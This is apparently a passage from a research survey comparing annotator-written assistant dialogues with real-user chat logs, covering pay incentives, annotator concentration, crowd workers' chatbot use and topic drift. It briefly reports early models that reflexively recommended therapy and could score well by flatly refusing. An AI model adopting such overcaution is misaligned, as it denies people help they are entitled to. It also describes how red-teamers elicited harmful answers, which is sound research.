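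These results are compatible if the length of a paid conversation depends on what the person is paid to do. A tester has to keep probing, while someone paid per conversation benefits from finishing quickly. Neither needs the Eritrean restaurant they ask for, so both have less reason than a hungry caller to correct the system when it gets the request wrong.

### How many people are speaking?

A large collection of dialogues can come mostly from a small group, like the 20 or so people behind about 80% of Anthropic's early data. One way to express this concentration is the effective number of authors:

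N_eff = 1 / Σ_i s_i²

Here s_i is the share of the data written by person i, and the sum is over all contributors. If 50 people each write 2%, the effective number is 50. If one of them starts writing half the data, it falls to about 4, and splitting the other half equally among more people would barely raise it.

Suppose that the 20 prolific annotators wrote 4% each and that 123 others shared the remaining 20% equally. The figure of 123 is an assumption: 143 people answered the project's demographic survey, and subtracting the 20 leaves 123. Then

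Σ_i s_i² = 20 × 0.04² + 123 × (0.20 / 123)² ≈ 0.0323

and N_eff is about 31. Two conversations chosen at random would have about a 3.2% chance of sharing an author, compared with 0.7% if all 143 people had written equal amounts.

The figure of 123 others is a weak assumption because survey respondents aren't a complete list of annotators, and most of these respondents belonged to a group that mainly did red-teaming. But it hardly affects the result, since the effective number would still be about 31 with 1,000 others. The assumption that the top 20 wrote equal amounts matters far more. If one of them wrote 20% of the data and the other 19 shared 60%, the effective number would fall to about 17.

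The select group that Anthropic later relied on was just as small, with about 30 members, roughly half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork. The Mechanical Turk half usually produced 80–85% of the group's weekly comparisons. If members within each half contributed equally, the group had an effective size of 20 to 22.

Red-teaming involved more people: Ganguli and colleagues had 324 workers, though about 50 of them made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attempts. Assuming equal shares among those 50 and equal shares among the rest, the same calculation gives about 77 effective authors.

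When a few annotators write much of the data, one person's habits can affect the whole prompt distribution. If an annotator who writes 4% of the conversations opens half of hers with a question about baseball, those conversations make up 2% of the dataset. If she were one of 143 equal contributors, they would make up about 0.35%. Held-back test data wouldn't expose the problem, because it would include her conversations too.

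### OpenAssistant's many volunteers

The OpenAssistant project drew on a far larger group. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report more than 13,500 volunteers and 161,443 messages in 35 languages, though English and Spanish dominate. They say a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion but don't state how much, so readers can't work out how many volunteers the dataset effectively represents.

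In OpenAssistant, different volunteers could also write the user's messages within a single conversation. The website assigned tasks one message at a time, so a volunteer could receive somebody else's conversation and have to write the user's next message. Suppose one volunteer asks how to revive a sourdough starter, the assistant asks how it smells, and a second volunteer has to reply. The second volunteer can read the conversation but has never smelled the starter, so the reply may be invented even if the opening question came from a real need.

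The guidelines asked volunteers for questions that "reflect real-life situations and needs", and for variety in phrasing, politeness and the amount of context. People asking for their own purposes give as much context as they think the problem requires, but a volunteer following these guidelines might leave context out because the dataset already has plenty of detailed questions.

### Who they were

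The survey tables in Bai and colleagues cover 115 general workers and 28 select workers, all based in the United States if they came through Mechanical Turk. Some categories are combined here:

| | General workers (115) | Select workers (28) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 46% |
| Aged 25–44 | 59% | 82% |
| Aged 55 or over | 16% | 0% |
| White | 82% | 68% |
| College or graduate degree | 64% | 71% |

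The figures for the 115 general workers match those that Ganguli and colleagues published for 115 of their 324 red-teamers, so the two tables almost certainly describe the same people. Ganguli and colleagues note that their workers were about twice as likely as the US population to have a college degree. The select workers matter more for the helpfulness data, but only 28 of them responded, so each accounts for 3.6 percentage points.

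None of the select workers who answered was 55 or older. A worker who asked about living on a pension would probably have been imagining it or asking on behalf of a relative. They could still write a sensible question, and PRISM's participants often asked the same things whatever their background. But an older person might have known which form was causing the trouble. Because both surveys were anonymous, the researchers can't check whether workers of different ages wrote different prompts.

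OpenAssistant's contributors were mostly male, though diverse in other ways. Of the 270 who answered a survey, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Kilcher and colleagues advertised the survey on the project's Discord chat server, so it probably over-represents the most active volunteers. They suggest choosing conversation topics from random Wikipedia pages to reduce the influence of contributors' own interests. That would widen the range of subjects, but it would also replace questions a volunteer might have with questions about randomly chosen subjects.

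### Writing to a chatbot with a person reading

People may also change their manner when they write to a machine. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared customers' messages to human agents with messages to chatbots built on language models. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities:

| Quality | Score for messages to human agents, relative to chatbots |
|---|---|
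| Politeness and formality | 14.5% higher |
| Grammar | 5.3% higher |
| Variety of vocabulary | 1.4% higher |
| Informativeness, clarity and strength of emotion | No significant difference |

Zhang and Yu also describe messages to chatbots as shorter, but length isn't one of the six qualities they measured, so the evidence for bluntness is stronger than the evidence for brevity. Judging by the published description, customers weren't randomly assigned to a person or a chatbot, so some of the difference could come from the problems they brought.

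Like users, annotators write to a chatbot, but they know that a person may read the conversation and judge their writing. Anthropic chose its select workers based on their writing. OpenAssistant's volunteers rated one another's prompts for quality and politeness, and had guidelines against leaving typos or grammatical errors in their prompts. Zhang and Yu cite an earlier study of chat services in which people wrote longer and more complex messages when they knew a human was involved, mainly because they cared about the impression they made.

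Zhang and Yu studied customers rather than annotators, but if annotators react in the same way, their messages will tend to be more polished than those of ordinary users. This inference fits Tavares's earlier finding, cited in *Plan-Grounded Large Language Models for Dual Goal Conversational Settings* (2024), that natural users were more diverse than paid workers and gave noisier input.

Telling every annotator to be curt may not solve the problem. Zhang and Yu trained a small model to identify what a customer wanted, using 13,000 messages written to human agents, and tested it on 1,357 messages written to chatbots. Replacing the training messages with blunt rewrites by Claude, such as "paris next month. flights hotels?", reduced accuracy by 2.6% compared with training on the originals. Elaborate, formal rewrites reduced it by 1.8%. Combining the originals with both kinds of rewrite raised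 it by 2.9%, but the combined set was about three times as large, so variety may not account for the whole gain. Claude's blunt messages may also differ from those that real customers write.

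## Why do the tasks come out short, easy or repetitive?

Annotators often have a reason to write short, easy requests even when they could write long, difficult ones. Under a fixed fee they earn the same for both, but the difficult ones usually take longer to think up, write and judge.

### A fixed fee for each conversation

Imagine that a developer pays $3 for every finished conversation. If a conversation takes t minutes, the annotator earns

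hourly earnings = $3 × 60 / t

At $3 per chat, an annotator who spends six minutes asking what to cook for a vegetarian guest earns $30 an hour. One who spends fifteen minutes finding a tenancy agreement, pasting it in and asking about several clauses earns $12 an hour, even though the developer may learn more from that chat.

The t minutes include waiting for the model and reading both answers, so a fixed fee also discourages requests that produce long replies. When annotators told Anthropic that one version of its model was slow, Bai and colleagues raised the fee. A slow model delays every annotator, so the extra time is easy to price, but it is harder to tell whether one annotator took fifteen minutes because her question was difficult or because she took a break.

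Anthropic's actual fees for red-teaming give similar results. Ganguli and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and found that workers could finish at least two sets an hour. At two sets an hour, workers spend six minutes on each conversation and earn $15 to $19 an hour. If they had spent fifteen minutes on each, they would have earned $6 to $7.60 an hour, about half of California's minimum wage at the time.

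The researchers asked for four turns per conversation but did not strictly enforce this. Most conversations lasted between one and four turns, and some went on longer. The fee and the instruction both gave annotators a reason to stop at four, and nobody ran the project with a different fee to separate their effects.

Bai and colleagues' select group allows a rough comparison of payment methods, because Anthropic paid the Mechanical Turk half by the task and could pay the Upwork half by the hour. In a typical week, the Mechanical Turk half produced 80–85% of the comparisons, or about four to six times as many per person. Bai and colleagues say this was because the Mechanical Turk workers tended to take on more work and because their pay encouraged quicker conversations.

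If the Mechanical Turk workers put in twice as many hours, they worked two to three times as fast. If they put in four times as many, most of the difference in speed disappears. The researchers do not report hours, and people chose their own platform, so how much pay affected speed is unknown. A quick conversation also isn't necessarily an easy one, since an annotator can save time by typing faster or comparing the answers less carefully.

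### Reusing a sentence

An annotator can also save time by writing one prompt and changing a few words to make others. In "Write a limerick about a heron", the annotator can replace "limerick" with "sonnet" or "heron" with "badger". With ten kinds of poem and fifty animals, the annotator can make 500 prompts from one idea.

Ganguli and colleagues found that some annotators in their red-teaming project used a sentence frame with two blanks, which let them produce many attacks without considering whether each one was useful. The researchers considered these data low quality and attributed the practice to pay, since Mechanical Turk workers earn more if they complete more tasks in the same time.

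The instructions asked annotators to be creative and keep each attack to a single topic, and annotators had to describe their plan before starting. The five conversations in a set typically covered five different topics. These rules did little to prevent annotators from reusing a template, because an annotator who put a new word in the blank could plausibly claim a new topic.

The 50 or so most prolific red-teamers made some 620 attacks each on average, compared with fewer than 30 for everyone else. A template used by one of the 50 would therefore do much more damage to the dataset than one used by another annotator, but Ganguli and colleagues do not report how many attacks followed a template or who wrote them. They found no significant influence of prolific or unusually effective annotators on their main results, but those results concerned how easily people could attack different models,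 not the variety of the prompts.

The developer sometimes requests the repetition, as OpenAI did with its few-shot prompts. Whether or not the developer requested it, a filter that removes only exact duplicates would miss it, because the tasks differ in small details, such as the animal in each limerick.

### The cost of checking an answer

Judging an answer also takes time, especially if the annotator checks its facts, as Bai and colleagues asked in their longer instructions. Under the $3 fee, an annotator might spend six minutes asking how a widow inherits her husband's pension and another nine finding out which answer is right. Those nine minutes reduce her earnings from $30 an hour to $12.

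She can avoid the loss by choosing the answer that sounds better, but that makes the comparison less reliable. Or she can ask for a birthday poem, which she can judge just by reading it. She can do either in good faith, and the poems may still give the developer a good comparison. But if many annotators ask for poems, the collection will contain a lot of them and few questions about pensions.

Some hard questions have answers that are quick to check. A crossword clue may be hard to solve, but its solution takes seconds to recognise. The effort of checking therefore discourages annotators from choosing some difficult subjects more than others, especially those in which a wrong answer looks as good as a right one.

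### When agreement scores penalise hard questions

Developers often check annotators by giving the same comparison to several people and measuring how often they agree. Bai and colleagues tried this by having annotators review one another's conversations. As the conversations grew more sophisticated, choosing between the answers became harder, and annotators who frequently discussed difficult topics often received lower agreement scores.

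A small calculation shows how large the penalty could be. Let p be the proportion of careful annotators who would prefer the first of two answers. If two careful people choose independently, they agree with probability

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

On an easy question, where 90% of careful people prefer the same answer, a careful annotator and a careful reviewer will agree 82% of the time. On a hard one, where only 60% do, they will agree 52% of the time. Someone who chooses at random will agree with the reviewer 50% of the time on either question, so a careful annotator who asks only hard questions would score just two points higher.

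An annotator who asks only easy questions could match that 52% by judging one comparison in 16 carefully and guessing the rest. If a developer dropped everyone who scored below 70%, a careful annotator would have to make at least 60% of her questions easy to keep the job.

Annotators at Anthropic did not face this penalty, because Bai and colleagues decided that agreement was a poor guide to the quality of a conversation and did not use it to assess workers. They also considered rating annotators by how well they reviewed other people's conversations, but these ratings matched the researchers' own spot-checks poorly. They kept the method of reading samples of the dialogues, which at least allowed an annotator to get credit for a difficult subject.

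### Paying for careful judgements

The division of annotators' choices into careful ones and guesses comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*. They treat annotation as a principal–agent problem, in which one party pays another for effort it cannot observe directly. They expect unmonitored annotators to save effort by labelling at random. They argue that expert checks work poorly because people can legitimately prefer different answers, so they propose self-consistency monitoring, which tests whether an annotator's judgements agree with one another.

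Liu and colleagues then compare two ways to turn such a test into pay. A binary contract has two levels of payment, such as a basic fee and a bonus for passing a threshold. In a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the average result of the checks. Both leave the developer worse off than if it could see quality directly, but the shortfall shrinks as it checks more comparisons:

| Contract | Approximate size of the shortfall |
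|---|---|
| Binary | 1 / √(I · n · log n) |
| Linear | 1 / (I · n) |

Here n is the number of comparisons checked, and I measures how much each check reveals about the annotator's care. Quadrupling the number of checks cuts the linear contract's shortfall to a quarter, but the binary contract's only to a little under half. The researchers prove that no contract shrinks the shortfall at a faster rate than the linear one.

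In the model, the prompts already exist, so annotators decide only how carefully to judge. In a live conversation they also decide what to ask. An annotator paid for consistent judgements could improve her score by asking questions where one answer will obviously be better, so a contract that made her more careful might also make her questions easier. This is an inference from the model's limits, and nobody appears to have tested it on people who write their own prompts.

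### Running out of ideas

Bai and colleagues' three batches of helpfulness data contain about 118,000 comparisons, or roughly 29,500 conversations at four comparisons each. As a rough estimate, if the 30 select annotators wrote 80% of these conversations in equal shares, each had to begin nearly 800, and few people have that many problems of their own to ask about.

Anthropic also discouraged repetition, so an annotator who had already asked how to bake banana bread might next ask how Roman bakers made their bread rise. Bai and colleagues suspected experienced annotators of making "esoteric" requests like this one, which isn't repetitive and may not be easy.

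*Cascading Biases* (2022) did not find that annotators took more shortcuts as they completed more tasks, as fatigue might lead them to do. It studied people who wrote questions about passages of text, and compared signs of shortcuts, including low time and low effort, with the number of examples each person had already completed. The average correlations were between −0.09 and 0.02, and none was significant. Shortcuts were also not significantly more common for longer passages or for passages with fewer named people, places or organisations.

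This is evidence against the simple explanation that people write worse questions as they get tired. But each passage gave the annotators something new to ask about, which a person facing an empty chat window doesn't have. The study therefore doesn't rule out that annotators without a passage run out of subjects.

### Getting the ideas from a chatbot

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, annotators who can't think of anything to write have been able to ask a chatbot for ideas. If an annotator pastes its suggestions into the chat window without telling anyone, the developer pays for a human user but in effect gets a user simulator.

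No public study seems to have measured how often people who write prompts for assistants use language models to do it. The available studies cover other kinds of paid writing. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) used recorded keystrokes and a program trained to recognise machine-written text to estimate that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models when summarising research abstracts. Summarising is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so those workers were probably more tempted to use one than they would be when writing a one-line question.

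A larger team repeated the task in July 2023 on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. About a third of the 168 workers used a chatbot, according to *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023). In a second experiment with 720 workers, an estimated 27.6% used one when there were no restrictions. The estimate fell to 15.9% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use one and showed the abstract as an image that could not be copied.

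The suspected machine summaries contained more of the important keywords than the human ones (40.1% compared with 31.2%), but they were much more alike. A developer checking them one at a time might have preferred them, because the loss of variety is noticeable only when reading many together. Directly asking people not to use a chatbot also lowered the keyword score of the summaries they wrote themselves.

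Those figures are three years old. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged people who copied questions out and pasted answers in, or who admitted using a chatbot. This applied to 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together.

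One survey question, which took a little imagination, asked people whom they would invite to dinner. Sixteen of the 46 people flagged as chatbot users chose a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153. On a longer question about drone data, flagged answers had a median of 31 words, compared with 12 for the others, and covered more themes, but they were more alike in meaning. If prompts follow the same pattern, chatbot use would make individual prompts longer but the collection more repetitive.

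However, some of these differences may reflect the platforms, since 41 of the 46 flagged people came from Mechanical Turk and almost everyone else came from Prolific. Xu and Malkin also could not confirm who had used a chatbot, and their samples were small.

The timing data complicate the explanation based on pay. The flagged participants took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. People may use a chatbot to save effort rather than time, or do something else while the survey is open. A developer who looks only for suspiciously fast workers could miss those who use a chatbot.

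Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from online workers. Of these, 44 said they had seen chatbot-written responses. Among those 44, 28 named unusually fast completion as a sign, and 14 named close similarity between different workers' answers. The survey doesn't show what share of workers used chatbots, and some of the other 56 researchers may have missed such responses. Six of the 44 kept the suspected responses in their data without special treatment.

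Preventing chatbot use doesn't guarantee better writing. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for 51 Mechanical Turk workers, 29.4% gave poor answers, such as a bare "yes" to an open question or an off-topic reply. Asking people not to use AI worked better on Prolific, where Xu and Malkin flagged nobody who got the request, but they had flagged only four of the 50 people in the original version of the survey. An annotator who can't think of a task and can't use a chatbot may just repeat an easy request, such as asking for another limerick.

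### Hourly pay, experts and harder prompts

These pressures don't make short or easy tasks inevitable. Annotators will write difficult requests if the developer asks for them and pays for the time. OpenAI's contractors wrote prompts nearly three times as long as its customers', and Meta asked for more complex prompts in successive rounds of Llama 3.

Paying by the hour removes the direct reward for finishing quickly. In the earlier example, an annotator on $20 an hour earns the same whether she asks about the vegetarian guest or the tenancy agreement. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on platforms such as Upwork, where they could pay this way. This was their impression, and they did not compare the difficulty or variety of what the two groups asked. The Upwork group also produced far fewer comparisons. Hourly pay doesn't give annotators ideas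 for tasks, and an annotator who fears losing the job over slow work still has a reason to hurry.

Higher pay may also improve the work, as the full title of *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) states. In that study, 56% of annotators given clear rules said the instructions had helped a lot, compared with 43% of those given more general standards. But the researchers chose the images, so better pay and clearer rules might help annotators judge a given example more accurately without leading them to choose harder ones.

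Expert annotators can check answers that a general worker could check only slowly or not at all. A pensions adviser might know at once which account of the widow's inheritance is right, so asking about it would take much less effort. Ganguli and colleagues suggested bringing in specialist organisations for red-teaming that required knowledge their workers might lack. Lambert describes developers now paying people mainly for difficult tasks and for prompts, which suggests that easy questions from general workers make up less of what companies buy than they used to. There is little public evidence on how experts' prompts differ from other annotators', and an expert on a fixed fee would still earn more by asking something simple.

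Developers can also collect easy prompts and then discard them. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes removing "more than 50% of our data tagged as easy" before fine-tuning, using Llama models to judge difficulty. The phrase is ambiguous, but it seems to mean half of all the data rather than half of the easy portion, because Meta says later in the text that it pruned 95% of the fine-tuning data for its largest model, Behemoth, compared with 50% for the smaller ones.

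Meta filtered prompts again during reinforcement learning and kept only those of medium or high difficulty. For Behemoth, it also dropped prompts with "zero advantage", which means that the model's several attempts at a prompt all scored the same. Training then has no better attempt to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from prompts so easy that every attempt succeeds or so hard that every attempt fails.

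The 50% may not reflect how many easy questions annotators write, because Meta does not say who wrote the data it removed. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that tracks what AI developers disclose, lists people's conversations with the Meta AI chatbot among the sources of training data in its *Meta Transparency Report*. Some of the discarded prompts may therefore have come from real users, who also ask plenty of easy questions. A prompt that is easy for Llama may also not seem easy to an annotator, since the model can correctly answer every time a question that took her half an hour to write.

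## How do topics move within an annotator's conversation?

After choosing an answer, an annotator has to decide whether to stay with the problem she opened with or move on to something else. Topic drift is the movement of a conversation away from its original subject or task. Someone with a leaking tap will probably keep asking about it until it stops dripping, but an annotator who made up the leak can change the subject as soon as something else looks more interesting.

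### Four ways to continue

Suppose an annotator asks for a packing list for a week's walking in the Scottish Highlands, and the model lists boots, waterproofs and a dozen other things.

She might deepen the task by building each message on the model's last answer. For example, she asks which boots are best for bogs, the model recommends a pair with gaiters, and she asks how to fit them.

Or she might have the model revise its answer. She says she is flying with hand luggage only, and it cuts the list by half. Real users often do this bluntly. In an example from *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a student replied to an answer from ChatGPT with "no i mean without using boolean".

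She could also change the subject and ask how to get red wine out of a carpet. The model suggests salt and cold water, and Scotland doesn't come up again. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) calls such an abrupt switch a "pivot".

Straying is different because it depends on the brief. The carpet question strays if the brief told her to plan a holiday, but not if she was free to discuss anything. She can also stray while staying close to the subject. If she asks who first climbed Ben Nevis, she and the model are still talking about Scottish mountains, but the answer doesn't help plan the holiday. A researcher therefore needs the brief as well as the transcript to identify straying.

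The model can also lead the conversation by asking a question. In their longer instructions, Bai and colleagues told annotators to value answers that drew out information the model would need later, but not irrelevant questions that only prolonged the chat. The annotators' choices could therefore affect how often later versions of the model led the conversation.

### What keeps an annotator writing

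Some developers set a minimum length for dialogues. For *Taskmaster-1*, Byrne, Krishnamoorthi and colleagues (2019) collected 13,215 dialogues about six everyday errands, such as ordering pizza and booking cinema tickets. In the written dialogues, one worker made up both the user's and the assistant's messages. The sample instructions required at least ten turns for each side and provided space for 15.

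These dialogues averaged about 22 messages, or 11 for each side, just above the minimum. The minimum may have lengthened some of them, but it can't fully explain their length. In the spoken dialogues, workers talked to a human operator who posed as an automated assistant, and the sample instructions for users set no minimum. Yet in a comparison of 5,000 dialogues of each type, the spoken ones were slightly longer, at 24 messages. Booking a cinema ticket takes several questions anyway, and the operators had instructions to spread their questions over several turns.

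A worker who has booked the ticket by the seventh turn still has three turns to fill. She could ask how long the film lasts, or make the first showing sell out. In one published example, Byrne and colleagues had asked for a conversation with ticket problems. The worker made the user try two films, find the convenient showings sold out and give up. Byrne and colleagues also told some users in the spoken dialogues to change their minds after ordering the first item, so the data would overstate how often people do this spontaneously.

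Corrections in the written dialogues are also staged, since the worker has to decide that the assistant will get something wrong. Byrne and colleagues note that a person writing both sides never experiences the kind of misunderstanding that frustrates two people talking to each other.

In projects like Anthropic's, the annotator also has a reason to continue because each further message produces another comparison. Following up is usually easier than starting again, since she can ask about something in the last answer. If the model mentions that midges are worst in still weather, she can ask why wind bothers them, then how insects fly in a breeze, then whether drones have the same trouble. Each question follows from the last answer, but the conversation is no longer about the holiday. She could have sent the same messages out of curiosity, so the transcript wouldn't show whether she was interested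 or just needed three more comparisons.

Bai and colleagues suggest having the model write a text in stages, which counters topic drift because it lets annotators fill several turns without looking for a new subject.

For *MG-ShopDial*, Bernard and Balog (2023) paired people playing customers with people playing shopping assistants. They first tried crowd workers, but some left because replies were slow, some sent very short messages that didn't meet the requirements, and others chatted about unrelated topics. The researchers then trained 21 volunteers from their own social and professional circles to replace the crowd workers.

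Bernard and Balog also tried different time limits. Participants given 13 or 15 minutes barely had time to start asking about products, while those given 20 finished early or strayed from the scenario. The researchers settled on 17 minutes and collected 64 dialogues, which averaged 34 messages of seven or eight words each. The trained volunteers wrote short messages too, so short messages alone don't mean that someone is uncooperative.

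The volunteers' conversations usually began with recommendations, moved on to questions about the products, and sometimes returned to recommendations. Bernard and Balog suggest that customers who asked for more options may have disliked the first ones. But each customer had a checklist of things to do: state their preferences, ask questions, and then request a refined list with new constraints. They may have returned to recommendations only because that was the next step.

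### Continuing from the better or the worse answer

An annotator also moves the conversation by choosing which answer stays in it. A small calculation with invented figures shows how quickly this separates Anthropic's helpfulness conversations, which continued from the better answer, from its red-teaming ones, which continued from the more harmful one. Suppose that half of the model's answers are good, half are bad, and each answer is independent of the others:

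| What happens at each turn | Chance that the answer kept is good | Chance that three in a row are good |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator keeps the better of two answers | 75% | 42% |
| A user receives a single answer | 50% | 12.5% |
| The annotator keeps the worse of two answers | 25% | 1.6% |

The real gap may be wider, because a model that has just given a harmful answer may be more likely to give another. Suppose a red-teamer asks how to get back at a noisy neighbour. One answer suggests talking to him and the other suggests letting down his tyres. The red-teamer keeps the second and asks how to avoid being seen. The model then generates two new answers from a conversation in which it has already suggested letting down the tyres.

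Bai and colleagues wanted the model to learn "hostage negotiation", their term for explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. But after the first turn, the red-teaming data contained no examples of a sophisticated answer to a harmful request. The model mostly learned what to avoid from this data, and it could easily score well by flatly refusing. At an earlier stage, many of their models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

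The researchers partly solved this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They also advised letting red-teamers continue from the better answer. But in early versions of the experiment, some annotators found it confusing to provoke bad behaviour while choosing the least harmful response, and this often led to errors in the data.

Continuing from the better answer should also give annotators fewer occasions to correct the model in the helpfulness data. In the example above, both answers are bad 25% of the time, while a user who sees a single answer gets a bad one 50% of the time. An annotator as demanding as that user would have half as many occasions to correct the model. This is an inference from the set-up, as Bai and colleagues do not report how often annotators made corrections.

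### Measuring drift

One way to measure drift is to convert each user message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare later messages with the first. If e₁ is the embedding of the first user message and e_k that of the k-th, then

drift_k = 1 − (e₁ · e_k) / (|e₁| |e_k|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. A drift of 0 means they point in the same direction, and a drift of 1 means they are at right angles. With the previous message's embedding in place of e₁, the formula measures the drift from one message to the next.

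Real embeddings often contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an invented example:

| What the user writes | Embedding | Distance from first message | Distance from previous message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how to make lentil soup | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | — |
| Asks what else to serve to twelve guests | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Asks how to seat twelve people in a small flat | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.72 | 0.20 |
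| Says thanks | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The second message has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the first, so its drift is 0.2. The third message is as close to the second as the second is to the first, but much further from the first message, about soup. Measuring the distance from both the previous message and the first one helps distinguish this gradual movement from a sudden switch to carpet stains.

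The last row shows a fault in the measure. Saying thanks doesn't change the subject, but the message gets the maximum score in this example. A pasted document can cause the same problem. If someone asks for help with a cover letter and then pastes in the job advertisement, the advertisement will dominate the second embedding, although the task is the same. Short follow-ups are also hard to score. One student in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* wrote "can you elaborate more on 2", which has no recognisable subject without the answer it refers to.

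*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) uses the same cosine distance to compare the opening prompts of a person's successive conversations. Its data separate the request from any pasted context, any role given to the model, and the general wording. Separating later messages in the same way would reduce the problem with pasted documents, and a researcher could leave out messages that contain no request.

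The scale also needs a baseline. When Zhu and colleagues compared the general wording of different users, the average distance was only about 0.16, so a score well below 1 can still represent a large difference. A study of drift could get this baseline by comparing each message with messages from unrelated conversations. To measure straying from the assigned task, it could replace e₁ with the task's embedding, since an annotator's first message may already be off topic.

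### What real users do next

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify user messages in multi-turn conversations from WildChat, which contains about a million conversations with ChatGPT. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) divides messages from real conversations into new requests, follow-ups with feedback, and follow-ups without it.

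The nearest comparison with paid users comes from Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*. They recruited 1,058 people through Prolific and asked each to complete two tasks of their own choosing, with ten minutes for each. Participants chatted with one of 20 models and privately noted their reasons for sending messages and their reactions to the answers. The *ThoughtTrace* and WildChat percentages below leave out the opening messages:

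| Source | New requests | Revisions or feedback | Other messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat users (Jin and colleagues, 2025) | 55% | 36% with feedback, 7% repeating the request without it | 2% praise |
| Real conversations (*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*) | 36% | 31% | 33% follow-ups without feedback |
| Paid participants (Jin and colleagues, 2026) | 17% | 4% | 76% extending the task, 3% variations on it |

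*ThoughtTrace* and the WildChat study use different labels, so comparing them doesn't show that paid participants stay on one task while real users change topics and complain. The WildChat study has no category for extending a task. It gives "Could you provide more details?" as an example of feedback, but *ThoughtTrace* would probably count that question as an extension. The WildChat study also counts a substantial reformulation of the original request as a new request, so its 55% doesn't mean that users changed the subject in more than half of their follow-ups.

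The models and settings differ as well. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, while *ThoughtTrace* included frontier models from 2026, which may have needed fewer corrections. *ThoughtTrace* participants also had a stated task and a timer, although they could start a new conversation or finish at any time.

In WildChat, 83% of user messages after the fifth turn were revisions with feedback. Most WildChat conversations are much shorter, and people who get what they want can leave, so the long ones may contain an unusual number of stubborn problems. The figure therefore doesn't mean that individual users become more critical as they go on. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) also uses WildChat but keeps only English technical conversations of five to ten rounds, so its sample is a poor guide to what users typically do.

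No known study applies one measure of drift, or one set of labels, to both annotator-authored dialogues and real-user logs, so whether annotators drift more or less than users has not been measured. It is also hard to predict from the pressures on annotators, since the need for another comparison can lead them to change the subject, while a request to write in stages can keep them on it.

### Habits from one conversation to the next

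More is known about how users change between conversations. In *Show or Tell?* (2026), Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno examined 211,414 opening prompts from WildChat. Long-term users tended to move from bare requests to requests with more context. Someone who used to ask for a cover letter and add the job description two messages later may start putting both in the opening prompt. Later conversations could then have fewer revisions because the user has become better at asking, but the study did not look beyond the first message.

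In their study of priming, Zhu and colleagues followed 7,955 WildChat users. Users kept bringing new tasks but soon settled on a few ways of wording them. For long-term users, the fitted curves imply about 14 kinds of request after 20 conversations, but only three or four kinds of general wording. Most of that wording appeared within the first five conversations.

Users who wrote "please" in one of their first five opening prompts used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. They may have formed the habit early, or they may have been polite to begin with. Zhu and colleagues tried to account for individual differences but acknowledge that they cannot establish cause from the logs. Habits also weren't permanent, since 246 users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to vary their wording again.

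Users settled on different wordings, so a log with thousands of users contains thousands of sets of habits. If Anthropic's 30 or so select annotators had likewise settled on three or four wordings each, they would have supplied only about a hundred in total. Discouraging repetition might have made them look for new subjects without changing how they asked.

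## How do annotator-authored dialogues differ from real-user logs when measured?

Researchers usually compare annotators' dialogues with two public logs of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Published figures show large differences in prompt length and the amount of sexual content, but little difference in the number of turns. The collections also come from different periods, models and websites, so it is hard to tell how much of each difference arises because annotators don't need the answers.

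### Free chatbots in exchange for conversations

For *WILDCHAT*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran two free chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site for hosting AI demonstrations. One used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to agree to data collection and then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish their data. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, excluding 14,743 conversations set aside for testing models. About three quarters of the conversations used GPT-3.5. The researchers used software to remove names, phone numbers and other identifying details before releasing the log.

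*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presents a million conversations from 210,479 IP addresses, collected from April to August 2023 on a website that offered 25 models free of charge. Visitors could chat with one model, compare two they had chosen, or use Chatbot Arena to compare two anonymous models picked at random and vote for the better answer. Nearly half the conversations are with one version of Vicuna, an open model that the site offered by default. The researchers did not pay users, but regularly published rankings of the models to keep them interested.

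Visitors to either site could ask whatever they liked and leave when they wanted. They may still differ from other users of AI assistants because they chose a free research service.

### Prompt length and number of turns

The table covers five annotator-authored collections and the two logs. Anthropic HH ("helpful and harmless") is the published data from Bai and colleagues' project. Dolly is a set of single requests and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. The number after ±, where available, is the standard deviation, which measures how widely lengths spread around the mean.

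| Collection | Who wrote the user's side | Mean tokens per prompt | Mean turns | Source |
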